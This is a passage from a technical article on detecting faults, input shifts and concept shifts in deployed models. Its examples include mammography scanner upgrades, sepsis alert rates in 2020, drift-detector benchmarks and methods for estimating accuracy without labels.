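A second sum does the same for falls. The alarm goes off when either sum exceeds 8. If every reading were 1.5 standard deviations above its forecast, g would grow by 1 each time and pass the threshold at the ninth reading. After the first alarm, the software collects 40 more samples and applies a fixed list of rules to attribute the alarm to the process, the instrument or the data path, or to mark the cause "undetermined". It records a lasting level change as a process change if the change was slow enough to be physically plausible.

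He injected 2,942 events of thirteen types: the nine faults above, a three-sample burst of false values, and three kinds of real change. The software detected 96.3% of them, with 0.22 false alarms an hour. The median delay was 0 seconds for data-path faults, 4 seconds for instrument faults and 20 seconds for real changes, which develop more slowly. The software attributed 91.2% of the detected events correctly from one channel, and adding a second channel that measured the rate of change raised this to 99.0%.

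Almost all the improvement from adding the rate channel came from drift. With only one channel, the software attributed 2 of the 207 drifts it detected to the instrument and called 176 real changes. With the rate channel, it attributed 198 of 213 to the instrument. When the one-channel version reported a real change, it was right only about 75% of the time.

Of the 108 missed events, 47 fell inside a 40-sample window that an earlier trigger had already opened. The other 61 raised no alarm. Nearly all of these were slow changes, which the forecast followed closely enough to keep the errors small. The slowest injected drift still moved the tank gauge by 0.6 cm a minute, so the test does not cover gradual loss of calibration over months.

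Klymenko next added the same faults to recordings from eight sensors on a real water-circulation rig. Detection fell to 80.8% and correct attribution to 84.5% of detected events, while false alarms rose to 3.6 an hour. Two of the sensors reported rounded values, which repeat by chance, so the software had switched off its exact-repeat checks on them. Across all eight sensors, it detected only about 63% of stuck values and replays, compared with more than 99% in simulation. The real signals also sometimes changed faster than the maximum rate he had set for them, and the software wrongly attributed 24 of the 112 real level shifts it detected to the instrument.

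The Skoltech Anomaly Benchmark comes from experiments on the rig in which its valves and pumps were deliberately disturbed. Klymenko's software detected 32 of the 33 disturbances, after a median of 15 seconds. A simple method that raises an alarm when a reading is more than four standard deviations from its recent average detected all 33, after a median of 35 seconds. But Klymenko's software raised 46 false alarms an hour, compared with 11 for the simple method. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, since most followed level changes in the rig that the benchmark does not label. Even so, those from Klymenko's software would have interrupted an operator every 78 seconds on average. The benchmark also does not label causes, so it can't test attribution.

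All these results come from a preprint by one author, who also designed the injected faults and the scoring. He fixed the settings before the main test and published the code, which guards against tuning, but he could still have chosen faults that suit the method. No instrument or data-path fault could affect his rate channel, so the 99.0% assumes that the two channels are perfectly independent. He tested plain telemetry that no learned component read, so the figures don't show which faults would have changed a model's output.

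### A scanner upgrade changes a model's output

Breast screening provides a well-documented case of an instrument change that affected a model's output. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner software upgrade that sharpened X-ray images in a way people could hardly see. The upgrade caused a several-fold increase in an AI reader's recall rate, which is the share of women called back for further tests because their images look suspicious.

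The scanners belonged to the screening service in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, where an evaluation ran a commercial AI reader on three years of stored images, so its decisions affected no patient. The same version of the AI reader would have recalled 8.3% to 13.2% of women each month with the old scanner software and 23.8% to 38.6% with the new software. Radiology staff who read the same images recalled 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and 2.5% to 7.9% after it.

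The timing makes it fairly certain that the upgrade caused the rise in recall rates. Four scanners were upgraded on different dates, and the recall rate for each rose at its own upgrade. A change in the women who attended would probably have affected all the scanners together. In the formula, the upgrade changed h, meaning that the same breast now produced a different image.

A monitor on the recall rate would have detected this quickly, without waiting for any diagnosis. At a recall rate of 10%, 100 women would produce 10 recalls, give or take 3, so 30 would stand out. The evaluators set separate thresholds for images from the old and new software, after which the AI reader recalled 13.0% of women and still found 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had detected.

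Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Google's AI reader processed 9,266 new cases live at 12 sites in London without influencing care. The researchers had chosen its thresholds using images from around 2016, and the live run started in late 2023. In the first two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. New thresholds lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10.0%.

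Newer scanners were one likely cause. In the older images, the AI reader recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. But Kelly and colleagues also found that the human readers had become more selective over the years and that the mix of cases had changed. Their data don't show how much each change contributed, whereas the staggered upgrades in Grampian made it possible to isolate one cause.

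In London the model ranked images equally well in the old and the new data, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both. Ranking can stay the same while decisions change if every score shifts by the same amount. Suppose that new software raises every score by 0.15, so that an image with cancer goes from 0.60 to 0.75 and a healthy one from 0.20 to 0.35. With a threshold of 0.30, the healthy woman now gets a recall letter, but a monitor that tracks only the AUROC cannot detect the fault because the order of the images has not changed.

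*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that automatically stretches and shifts the model's scores on images from the changed scanner until their distribution matches the one from the original scanner. About 250 unlabelled cases are enough. On images from one unfamiliar scanner, the method raised sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, from 0.295 to 0.651. It also restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity after simulated sharpening of the images. Several of the researchers worked for a company that sells a mammography reader.

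The repair assumes that the scanner caused the shift. If the scores rose because more of the women had cancer, matching the old distribution would push the recall rate back down and hide the extra cases. The same ambiguity arises in Klymenko's first proposition, with a temperature instead of a score. Separate thresholds for each device carry less of this risk if staff set them using cases with known outcomes. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a comparison of three devices, found that device-specific thresholds cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

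### Checks on the form of the data

Some faults are easier to find before the data reach the model. Naveed and colleagues list checks on the structure, completeness, freshness and consistency of incoming data. Tools such as TensorFlow Data Validation learn the expected structure from past data and flag records that break it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a service for chest X-ray software that combines such checks with monitoring of the model's outputs.

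In the invented hospital the checks might work as follows.

| Check | Question | A fault it catches | A fault that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Are all eight inputs present, in the right format? | Text arrives in the creatinine field. | The laboratory changes the units of lactate but not the field's name. |
| Completeness | How many values are missing? | A network outage leaves gaps. | The interface fills the gaps with the last known value. |
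| Freshness | How old is the time stamp? | The laboratory feed stops. | The interface re-sends Tuesday's results with Wednesday's time stamps. |
| Range | Is the value possible? | A temperature of 98.6 arrives where the model expects °C. | The cuff reads 103 for a patient at 88. |
| Exact repeat | Has this value occurred just before? | A stuck sensor sends 36.84 for an hour. | The interface swaps two patients' results. |

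Whether a range check catches a change of units depends on the quantity. A body temperature in Fahrenheit is far outside the range of living patients in Celsius, so the check catches it. But a normal lactate of 1.5 millimoles per litre is about 13.5 milligrams per decilitre. If 13.5 arrives without its unit, a check that allows values up to 20 will accept it, and the model will treat a healthy patient as critically ill.

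Klymenko's rig exposed a different weakness in exact-repeat checks, which raise false alarms when normal readings often repeat. His software switches them off when more than 20% of successive readings are identical or more than 5% of values repeat an earlier one. These checks would raise constant false alarms on oxygen saturation, because ward monitors report it in whole percentages and a stable patient may stay at 97% for an hour. Many other vital signs are also recorded as rounded numbers. A hospital could keep more decimal places in the raw feed for the checks to use, even if staff see only the rounded values.

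Range checks also miss a moderate shift in every value. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, studied an ultrasound technique that measures the stiffness of breast lumps by the speed of a wave through them. In the same 385 patients, the average first reading was 2.95 metres per second with the old software and 4.80 with the new. Readings of both sizes were common in the data used to build their models (average 4.02, standard deviation 2.08), so a range check based on those data would have accepted either.

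The shift also affected the models differently. The researchers had built their models on data from the old software, but with the new software the AUROC of two models rose, from 0.902 to 0.941 and from 0.872 to 0.934, while that of a third fell from 0.894 to 0.847. The new software separates benign from malignant lumps better, which evidently helped two of the models. A monitor that measured only the size of the input change could not have predicted which model would get worse.

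The most direct way to detect an upgrade is to read the software version, which mammography systems store in the header of every image. This check requires no statistics and works on the first image after the change. Mackenzie and colleagues collected headers from 498 mammography systems in the United Kingdom and found up to seven software versions in use for a single scanner model. However, a version check would miss a lot, because image-processing settings can differ between scanners with the same version. Manufacturers also store these settings in different places, often as strings of letters and numbers without a key, and header fields can be incomplete or wrong.

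A physical test does not depend on headers. British screening units regularly X-ray a phantom, a block with breast-like structures inside. The phantom does not change, so x is known, and any difference between two of its images must come from the instrument or the data path. Mackenzie and colleagues show two images of one phantom, taken on the same scanner five months apart with nearly the same exposure. The second, taken after the software and processing settings changed, has visibly higher contrast. But image processing may treat a phantom differently from real tissue, so an unchanged phantom image does not guarantee that patient images are unchanged.

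## Changes in the inputs the environment supplies

A hospital's model can receive data on patients unlike those in its training records even when the instruments are accurate and the data path works. This can happen when the hospital opens a transplant ward, when influenza arrives, or when a neighbouring hospital closes and its patients come to this one. A monitor can look for such input shifts without labels, but it must first represent each case as one or more numbers.

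### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

For a single input such as breathing rate, the number is simply the reading. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to decide whether two samples of such readings come from the same distribution. For every value v, it takes the share of readings at or below v in the reference sample, F_ref(v), and the same share in the recent sample, F_cur(v). The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

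D = max over v of |F_ref(v) − F_cur(v)|

In the winter example, the share of patients who breathe faster than 24 times a minute rises from 20% to 35%. The share at or below 24 falls from 80% to 65%, so the true gap is at least 0.15.

The threshold depends on the sample sizes n and m. At the 5% level, meaning one false alarm in 20 comparisons when nothing has changed, it is about

1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

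Two samples of 200 must therefore differ by about 0.136, and two samples of 100,000 by only about 0.006.

With 200 patients in each sample, the monitor can miss the winter change. The observed gap at 24 breaths varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.044, so it would fall below the 0.136 threshold in more than a third of comparisons. If the share of fast-breathing patients rose only to 30%, the gap at that point would exceed the threshold in about one comparison in five.

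With samples of 100,000, the test detects changes too small to matter. A rise in the share of fast-breathing patients from 20% to 21% would set off the alarm about 98% of the time but would hardly affect the model. The test checks whether two distributions differ at all, and over months in a hospital they nearly always do. A hospital with a lot of data would do better to choose the smallest gap that would matter, say 0.05, and ignore anything below it. The formula also assumes independent cases, so if the 100,000 readings are hourly values from 3,000 patients, the threshold of 0.006 is far too low and false alarms will be common.

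### Images and other complex inputs

An X-ray has too many pixels to test each one separately, so the monitor first compresses the image. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tried two ways of compressing 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The first used an autoencoder, a neural network that reduced each image to 512 numbers from which it could roughly rebuild the image. The second used the classifier's own outputs, one for each of 14 findings such as pneumonia.

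They then compared samples by their maximum mean discrepancy. This method computes many functions of each case, averages each function over each sample, and measures the distance between the two lists of averages. If the functions were just the breathing rate and its square, the method would respond to a change in the rate's mean or spread. With a rich enough set of functions and enough cases, it responds to any difference between the distributions.

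Shuffling the data can provide the threshold for an alarm. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between 200 reference X-rays and 200 recent ones. They then pooled all 400, divided them at random into two new groups of 200, recalculated the distance, and repeated this 999 times. If 29 of the 999 random divisions give a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + 29)/(1 + 999) = 0.03, and a monitor set at the 5% level raises an alarm. When nothing had changed, their monitors raised an alarm in one or two of every 30 tests, about as often as intended.

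However, compression can discard the change. Badea and colleagues reduced 1,024 numbers per image to 64 before the comparison. When they altered only a direction that the 64 numbers leave out, the monitor raised no alarm in six tests.

Image monitors also need large samples. Kore and colleagues compared two samples of chest X-rays, replacing a growing share of one with X-rays of men. With 4,000 images in each sample, the p-value fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40%. With 500 images in each, it never fell below 0.1, even at 50%. They point out that a small provider may need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

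### Shifts that leave the model unharmed

Much of the variation in a model's inputs does not affect its output. Suppose the model's last step computes 2a − b from two internal numbers a and b. A change in the input that adds 1 to a and 2 to b leaves the output the same, because 2(a + 1) − (b + 2) = 2a − b.

Badea and colleagues used this fact to build changes that were certain to be harmless. In two public chest X-ray classifiers, they changed the 1,024 internal numbers for each image only in directions that the final layer cancels out, so every output stayed the same apart from rounding error. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

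They also altered the images in 30 ways, including changes to brightness, blur, noise and rotation. Across both classifiers, the monitor on the internal numbers detected 97% of the alterations and the output monitor detected 52%. Calibration error fell in 22 of the 60 combinations of alteration and classifier, so some detectable shifts improved the match between predicted probabilities and outcomes.

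A monitor that estimates one kind of harm well can estimate another poorly. The average movement of the predicted probabilities gave the best estimates of how much the Brier score would worsen, with a typical error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for a rule that always guessed the average harm. The internal numbers did no better than that rule. For loss of AUROC, the internal numbers gave the better estimates, and the probabilities did worse than guessing the average.

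These alterations were artificial, and both classifiers fell below the minimum AUROC of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers used both anyway, disclosed the decision, and made no claim about clinical safety. Two other classifiers with AUROCs above 0.75 gave the same result in the tests with cancelled changes, so weak models probably do not explain the result.

Kore and colleagues used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural example. They compared samples of 500 X-rays from 30-day periods, with 30 days between them. The monitor that combined the autoencoder with the classifier's outputs detected the first wave, after a delay, and later its end. The classifier's average AUROC over its 14 findings hardly changed.

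That shift was not necessarily harmless. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so an average over them would not reflect a failure to recognise the new disease. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can affect such software too.

### Small shifts that do harm

A serious shift can be tiny in a hospital's overall data if it affects few patients. Suppose a new transplant ward holds 2% of all patients. Even if their readings lie entirely outside the usual range, the gap between the old and new overall distributions can't exceed 0.02. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs about 9,200 patients in each sample before its threshold falls that low.

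The damage is just as hard to find in overall performance. If the model misses 60% of deteriorations on the transplant ward and 20% elsewhere, and the ward has 2% of all deteriorations, the overall miss rate rises from 20% to 20.8%. A separate comparison of the ward's inputs would detect the shift quickly. With 50 transplant patients and 200 reference patients, the threshold is 0.215, and the gap would be close to 1. But someone has to choose the groups beforehand, and each additional test adds false alarms.

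Monitors may also respond more readily to some groups than to others. In the Mississauga data, replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to raise an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took 30%. Inpatients were also easier to detect than outpatients. Rarity might explain the first result but not the second, because young patients were rare in the data while inpatients were far more common than outpatients. Kore and colleagues found no explanation that fitted both results.

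### Which window to compare

The right window length depends on how the shift unfolds. In an abrupt shift, the distribution changes at one moment, as when the transplant ward opens. A short recent window suits this kind of shift because new cases soon fill it, but the small sample makes the test less sensitive.

Hinder and colleagues distinguish two slower forms. In a gradual shift, the old and new distributions coexist for a time, as when wards adopt a new admission policy one after another. In an incremental shift, the distribution changes smoothly, as when a population ages. Detecting either requires longer windows and a reference from well before the change. Suppose the share of fast-breathing patients rises by one percentage point a month. Comparing each month with the previous one gives a difference of only one point, while comparing it with the same month a year earlier gives a difference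 of 12 points.

In a recurring shift, the inputs return to an earlier distribution, as they do when influenza spreads each winter. Comparing January with October will raise an alarm every year, while comparing January with the previous January will raise one only if the two winters differ. However, an unusual winter will distort the next year's comparison.

Some methods adjust the window automatically. ADWIN (short for "adaptive windowing") keeps a window of recent values, splits it at many points, and tests whether the older and newer parts differ in mean. Conformal test martingales instead rank each case against all earlier ones, but they are slow to detect a change after a long stable period.

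### The window dilemma

A window covers a span of time, so it doesn't show the distribution at a single moment. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that a detected drift depends partly on where the windows begin and end. In their example, a bell-shaped distribution has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of i/10 at time i, so the mean rises from 0 at time 0 to 10 at time 100. The monitor is supposed to compare the distributions at these two times.

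The monitor has to split the data at some time k and compare the two parts. Because the mean rises at a constant rate, from 0 to 10 as time runs from 0 to 100, the means of the two parts differ by 5 wherever the split falls, which is half the true difference. If k is 50, the early part has a mean of about 2.5 and the late part about 7.5. Each part also has a standard deviation of about 1.8, because it mixes cases from different times. If k is 90, the late part has a mean of 9.5, close to the true end point, but the early part has a mean of 4.5, far from the true starting point. A small k reverses the problem.

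The monitor can also understate an abrupt shift. If the share of fast-breathing patients jumps by 15 percentage points at time 80, and the monitor splits data ending at time 100 at time 50, only 40% of the later part comes from after the jump, so the measured gap is 6 points.

In practice nobody knows the right k. The monitor may still detect a change, and in the example it easily would, but the size and date it reports depend on the split. Gower-Winter and colleagues go further and call drift detection "ill-posed". A detector outputs yes or no, and real data usually has no record of true drifts to check that output against. Researchers often test instead whether retraining a model after each alarm makes it more accurate. This is poor evidence that the alarms are correct, because retraining on newer data can improve accuracy even if the alarms come at random.

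### Alarms against routine retraining

Gower-Winter and colleagues used 11 streams of real data, including electricity prices, weather and insect sensors, to test how much the alarms contribute. The streams ranged from 1,600 to 581,012 cases. A model predicted each case before receiving its label.

The comparison used four detectors. DDM and ADWIN monitor the model's errors, while D3 and IBDD monitor the inputs. D3 trains a classifier to distinguish older cases from newer ones. Each detector was paired with two simple models, naive Bayes and a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as data arrive), and an alarm reset the model to learn from scratch. The comparison also included the adaptive random forest, which uses built-in detectors to replace its failing trees.

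The alternatives had no detector. Some models restarted from scratch at fixed intervals. Two ordinary random forests were retrained every 50 cases on most streams, and every 500 or 5,000 cases on three streams. One forest trained on only the latest block of cases, and the other trained on all cases so far.

Methods without a detector had the highest accuracy on eight of the 11 streams, and the adaptive random forest had the highest on the other three. On one of the eight, the most accurate method was a rule that repeats the last label. The adaptive forest could learn from each case immediately, while the ordinary forests had to wait for the next block, but the better of the two ordinary forests was still more accurate on five streams. When the adaptive forest had to follow the same schedule as the ordinary forests, the better ordinary forest was more accurate on all 11.

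That last figure overstates the benefit of retraining, because it picks the better forest after the results are known. Individually, the forest trained on the latest block won on seven streams and the forest trained on all the data won on eight. The choice between them made a large difference on a stream called Yoga, where training on all the data gave 79.0% accuracy and training on only the latest block gave 62.9%. On both insect streams, the latest block was better. Choosing between them requires knowing whether old cases still apply, which depends on how the data have drifted.

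Detectors also did better with the simple models. Naive Bayes with the best version of D3 had a median rank of 9 among the 22 methods tested, compared with 12 with scheduled restarts and 17 with no restarts.

The experiment is a good argument for scheduled retraining if a team gets labels promptly and can replace its model easily. Many teams can do neither. Lenders may wait years for a label, and a hospital can hardly validate a new model after every 50 patients. An alarm on the inputs can go off before the labels arrive, and it can prompt actions other than retraining, such as a closer look at a new ward or a halt to automatic decisions.

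Input monitoring can also show that a performance check is out of date. In an example from Kore and colleagues, a hospital tolerates at most 10% false alerts and checks 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month, in proportion to its patients. It finds 7 false alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% overall. Then the proportions reverse, and 90% of patients are women. The monthly check still gives 9%, but the true rate is now about 19%. Neither the model nor any measured error rate has changed. A monitor on patients' sex would reveal the problem, and the hospital could fix it by drawing a new sample for the check.

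The word "ill-posed" is also too broad. Whether two given windows come from the same distribution is a definite question, and a test can answer it with a known rate of false alarms. The data often don't show when the underlying process changed or by how much. Outside records sometimes do. For example, a hospital will have a record of when its transplant ward opened. Gower-Winter and colleagues want detection methods that report where and how the data have changed, which would help more with any of these decisions than an alarm alone.

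### Benchmarks of drift detectors

Lukats and colleagues published a benchmark in 2024 of detectors that need no labels. Gower-Winter and colleagues report that D3 and IBDD performed best, and that detectors that raised more alarms tended to do better, up to a point. Frequent alarms mean frequent retraining, so the better performance may be due as much to retraining as to detection.

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, measured detection directly by inserting changes at known points in seven real datasets. They shuffled the datasets to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random time, in 50 trials for each dataset and type of change. They counted an alarm as correct if it came within a set number of cases after the change, between 500 and 2,500 depending on the dataset.

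Of the 14 detectors, only two work without labels. ABCD(X) monitors the inputs, which it compresses and tries to rebuild. STUDD trains a second model to imitate the first and monitors how closely their outputs match. The table gives their results for abrupt changes beside those of SEED, one of the strongest detectors that use labels. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes detected, and a perfect score is 1.

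| Change after the chosen point | ABCD(X), no labels | STUDD, no labels | SEED, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input columns trade places | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Cases above the median of one input disappear | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| One class becomes rarer | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| One class receives another's label | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

ABCD(X) scored a near-perfect 0.98 on a change that resembles a data-path fault, as if heart rates arrived in the blood-pressure column. It failed almost completely to detect the disappearance of high values, which is closer to how an environment changes. This is probably because the remaining cases are ordinary ones, which it can reconstruct as well as before.

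A simpler monitor, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, might have done much better. When every value of an input above its median disappears, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap for that input is about 0.5, far above the 0.136 needed to signal a change with samples of 200. Cerqueira and colleagues did not include such a test, which would have to cover every input because nobody knows in advance which one will change.

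The detectors that used labels were also unreliable. One of them, GMA, detected nearly every change, but only 5% to 8% of its alarms were correct. Most detectors did worse when the change was gradual. Real streams may be harder, since shuffling the data removed the seasons and trends that cause false alarms in practice.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compares ten detectors on 16 streams. All ten monitor the model's errors, so the results don't apply to monitoring without labels. The rankings were unstable, which makes a published ranking weak evidence about how a detector will perform with another model and other data. On one stream with gradual changes, DDM had the best of three scores when the model was naive Bayes and the worst when it was a Hoeffding tree. ADWIN found the most changes but was among the detectors most prone to false alarms.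 The Page–Hinkley test ranked near the bottom in Cerqueira and colleagues' benchmark even after tuning, but was competitive here with its default settings.

### Sepsis alerts in spring 2020

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* found that the share of patients with an alert more than doubled after COVID-19 arrived. Its weekly figures make it possible to calculate when simple monitors would have raised an alarm.

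| Week beginning, in days after the first COVID-19 case | Patients | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 8.8% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |

In the eight weeks before the first case, the share averaged 9.0% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A monitor with a threshold of 10.3%, three standard deviations above the average, would have raised an alarm at the end of the week that began on day 7. A monitor on the number of alerts would not have raised one that week, because the 911 alerts a day were within the earlier range of 863 to 983. The hospitals had fewer patients, but each set off more alerts. These calculations use hindsight and the combined figures of 24 hospitals, which fluctuate less than those of a single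 hospital.

The extra alerts may have been correct, since the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the number of alerts can also be high without a pandemic. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers 227,091 hospital stays, found a high alert burden with the second version of the same model, although its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92.

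The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient because nurses reported that there were too many. Pausing the alerts required neither labels nor a new model, and monitoring the share of patients with alerts could have prompted the decision at least a week earlier.

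## Changes in how inputs relate to outcomes

Whether the extra sepsis alerts of spring 2020 were correct depends on P(Y|X), which can change while patients' readings stay the same.

In the invented hospital, 5% of ward patients have slightly low oxygen saturation and otherwise normal readings. Four in 100 of them used to deteriorate within 24 hours, so the model gives them a score of 0.04 and the system pages nobody. Then a new virus displaces the usual winter infections. It produces the same readings in the same number of patients, but 16 in 100 now deteriorate. This is a concept shift. The inputs, the scores and the number of pages stay the same, so only comparing predictions with outcomes reveals the change, as with the reversed rule.

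Many published methods for detecting concept drift nevertheless monitor only the inputs. They assume that the two kinds of change happen together, as Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Time to Retrain?*

That assumption is often reasonable, since a new virus would probably also change some readings. It is weakest where someone is trying to defeat the model. Fraudsters, for example, have an incentive to make their transactions look legitimate. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, injected changes into about 590,000 card transactions and monitored them without labels for simulated periods of 30 to 180 days. His combined monitor detected every input shift and every mixed shift, but no concept shift that left the inputs unchanged.

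P(Y|X) describes how outcomes depend on inputs, so outcomes paired with their inputs are direct evidence of whether it has changed. In the virus example, the hospital needs few pairs if it has decided beforehand to follow the low-oxygen patients. An alarm that triggers when four or more of 34 such patients deteriorate has a false-alarm rate of about 5% and detects the change about 80% of the time. About 680 patients must pass through the wards to supply those 34.

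### How many labels a monitor needs

Most monitors follow overall accuracy instead. Let p₀ be the accuracy before the change and p₁ the accuracy after it. If the hospital knows p₀ well, the number of labelled cases it needs is about

n = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

The constant z_α is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and z_β is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the change (the test's power). For a fall from 90% to 85%, the numerator is 1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357, or 0.794. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 250 cases.

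The formula divides by the square of the fall in accuracy, so detecting a small fall requires checking many cases. The table converts the case counts into time for a hospital whose staff check 50 cases a week and one whose staff check ten.

| Fall in accuracy | Labels needed | Weeks at 50 a week | Weeks at 10 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | about 70 | 1.4 | 7 |
| 90% to 85% | about 250 | 5 | 25 |
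| 90% to 88% | about 1,470 | 29 | 147 |
| 90% to 89% | about 5,730 | 115 | 573 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic. If the earlier accuracy comes from a sample no larger than the new one, detecting a fall to 85% takes about 540 cases in each. The change rarely begins on the first day of a batch, so the first affected batch usually mixes cases from before and after the change. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test, so a hospital that tests a fresh batch every five weeks can expect a false alarm about every two years, while one that tests every week can expect two or three a year.

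As with the transplant ward, a drop in accuracy for one small group barely changes overall accuracy. The virus cuts accuracy among the low-oxygen patients from 96% to 84%, but they are only 5% of the ward, so overall accuracy falls by 0.6 points. Detecting that drop from 90% takes about 15,700 labels.

Detecting a change takes longer when the outcome is rare. If 4% of patients deteriorate, a model that never pages anyone is 96% accurate, so the hospital would do better to monitor sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients for whom the system paged a nurse. By the same formula, detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% requires about 110 patients who deteriorated, or about 2,700 patients in all. At five deteriorations a week, collecting that many cases takes 22 weeks.

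### What unlabelled cases can reveal about accuracy

Because of such delays, researchers want to estimate accuracy from unlabelled cases. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved when this is possible.

A simplified sepsis alert shows the difficulty. Of all patients, 10% have sepsis. The alert goes off for 90% of them and for 10% of the others, so it is 90% accurate. It goes off for 18% of patients, and half of those have sepsis. One month it goes off for 34% of patients, and nobody yet knows the diagnoses. There are at least two explanations:

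1. Sepsis has become more common, but septic patients look as they did before, and so do the others. This is called label shift. Sepsis must then have risen to 30%, and the alert is still 90% accurate.
2. More patients have readings that set off the alert, but the risk that goes with those readings is the same. This is an input shift alone. Half of the alerts are still correct, and overall accuracy has fallen to 82%.

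The unlabelled data are identical in both cases. If the hospital rules out neither explanation and allows P(Y|X) to change in any way, accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

Garg and colleagues prove that even with perfect knowledge of the old labelled data and the new inputs, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if the assumptions leave exactly one possible P(Y|X) for the new data. If two remain possible, some classifier is more accurate under one than under the other. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best classifier for the new data, and no estimator works for every kind of shift.

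If only the distribution of inputs has changed, the monitor can make the estimate by weighting each old labelled case according to how common its inputs are now relative to before, P_new(x)/P_old(x). In the example, cases with an alert get a weight of 0.34/0.18 = 1.89 and the rest get 0.66/0.82 = 0.80, which gives the 82%. The method cannot account for new inputs that never occurred in the old data, because there are no old cases to weight.

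### Thresholded confidence

Classifiers of images or text usually return a confidence for each class, and Garg and colleagues use it in an estimator called average thresholded confidence. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on labelled validation cases from the old distribution and calculate its error rate. Suppose it gets 120 of 1,000 wrong, or 12%.
2. Give each case a score, such as the model's confidence in its chosen class. (The other score they tested, negative entropy, uses the confidence in every class.)
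3. Find the threshold that 12% of the validation cases fall below. Say it is 0.71.
4. Run the model on new, unlabelled cases and count those below 0.71. If there are 210 in 1,000, the estimated error rate is 21% and the estimated accuracy 79%.

The method requires only that the number of cases below the threshold continue to match the number of errors as the data change, so the 120 cases below the threshold need not be the same 120 that the model got wrong.

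They often do. On new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the negative-entropy estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. Simply averaging the model's confidence was off by 6.0 points, and a method based on how often two separately trained models disagree was off by 6.2. (For the first two methods, the researchers had recalibrated the confidences on validation data. The third compares only the classes that the two models choose.)

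The estimates were much worse when the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of a class, such as huskies for a model that had learned "dog" from terriers and spaniels. On one test the average error was 11.4 points, compared with 4.2 when the subtypes were familiar. On another it was 18.3 points. This matters for monitoring because unfamiliar subgroups, such as patients in a hospital's new transplant ward, are a common form of input shift.

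A pure concept shift leaves the estimate unchanged, as it does any signal computed from the inputs alone.

The same is true of confidence-based performance estimation, a method from the company NannyML that Solozobov describes as the main open-source approach. It calculates what the accuracy would be if every predicted probability were correct. For 100 patients with a score of 0.04 and no page, the estimate is four errors, or 96% accuracy. After the virus arrives, the estimate is still 96%, while the true figure is 84%. Solozobov objects that the method relies on calibration, which a concept shift destroys, and that its estimate is typically too high. The estimate can also be too low, for instance if a better treatment reduced the deteriorations from four in 100 to two.

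### Disagreement between plausible models

Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) has a narrower purpose: it aims to raise an alarm only at input shifts that harm the model, rather than to estimate accuracy. The method, described in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), starts from the idea that many different models can fit the same training data. If those models agree on a new case, the data probably determine the answer, but if they disagree, the deployed model's prediction may well be unreliable.

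The method has three stages.

The researchers trained a neural network whose last layer returns a range of plausible class scores for each case instead of a single set. The deployed model predicts the class with the highest average probability over that range.

During calibration, the monitor draws a batch of held-out cases from the old distribution, without their labels. It then draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for the batch, each from the plausible range, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the deployed model's predictions. Repeating this for 1,000 batches gives a distribution of maximum disagreement under normal conditions.

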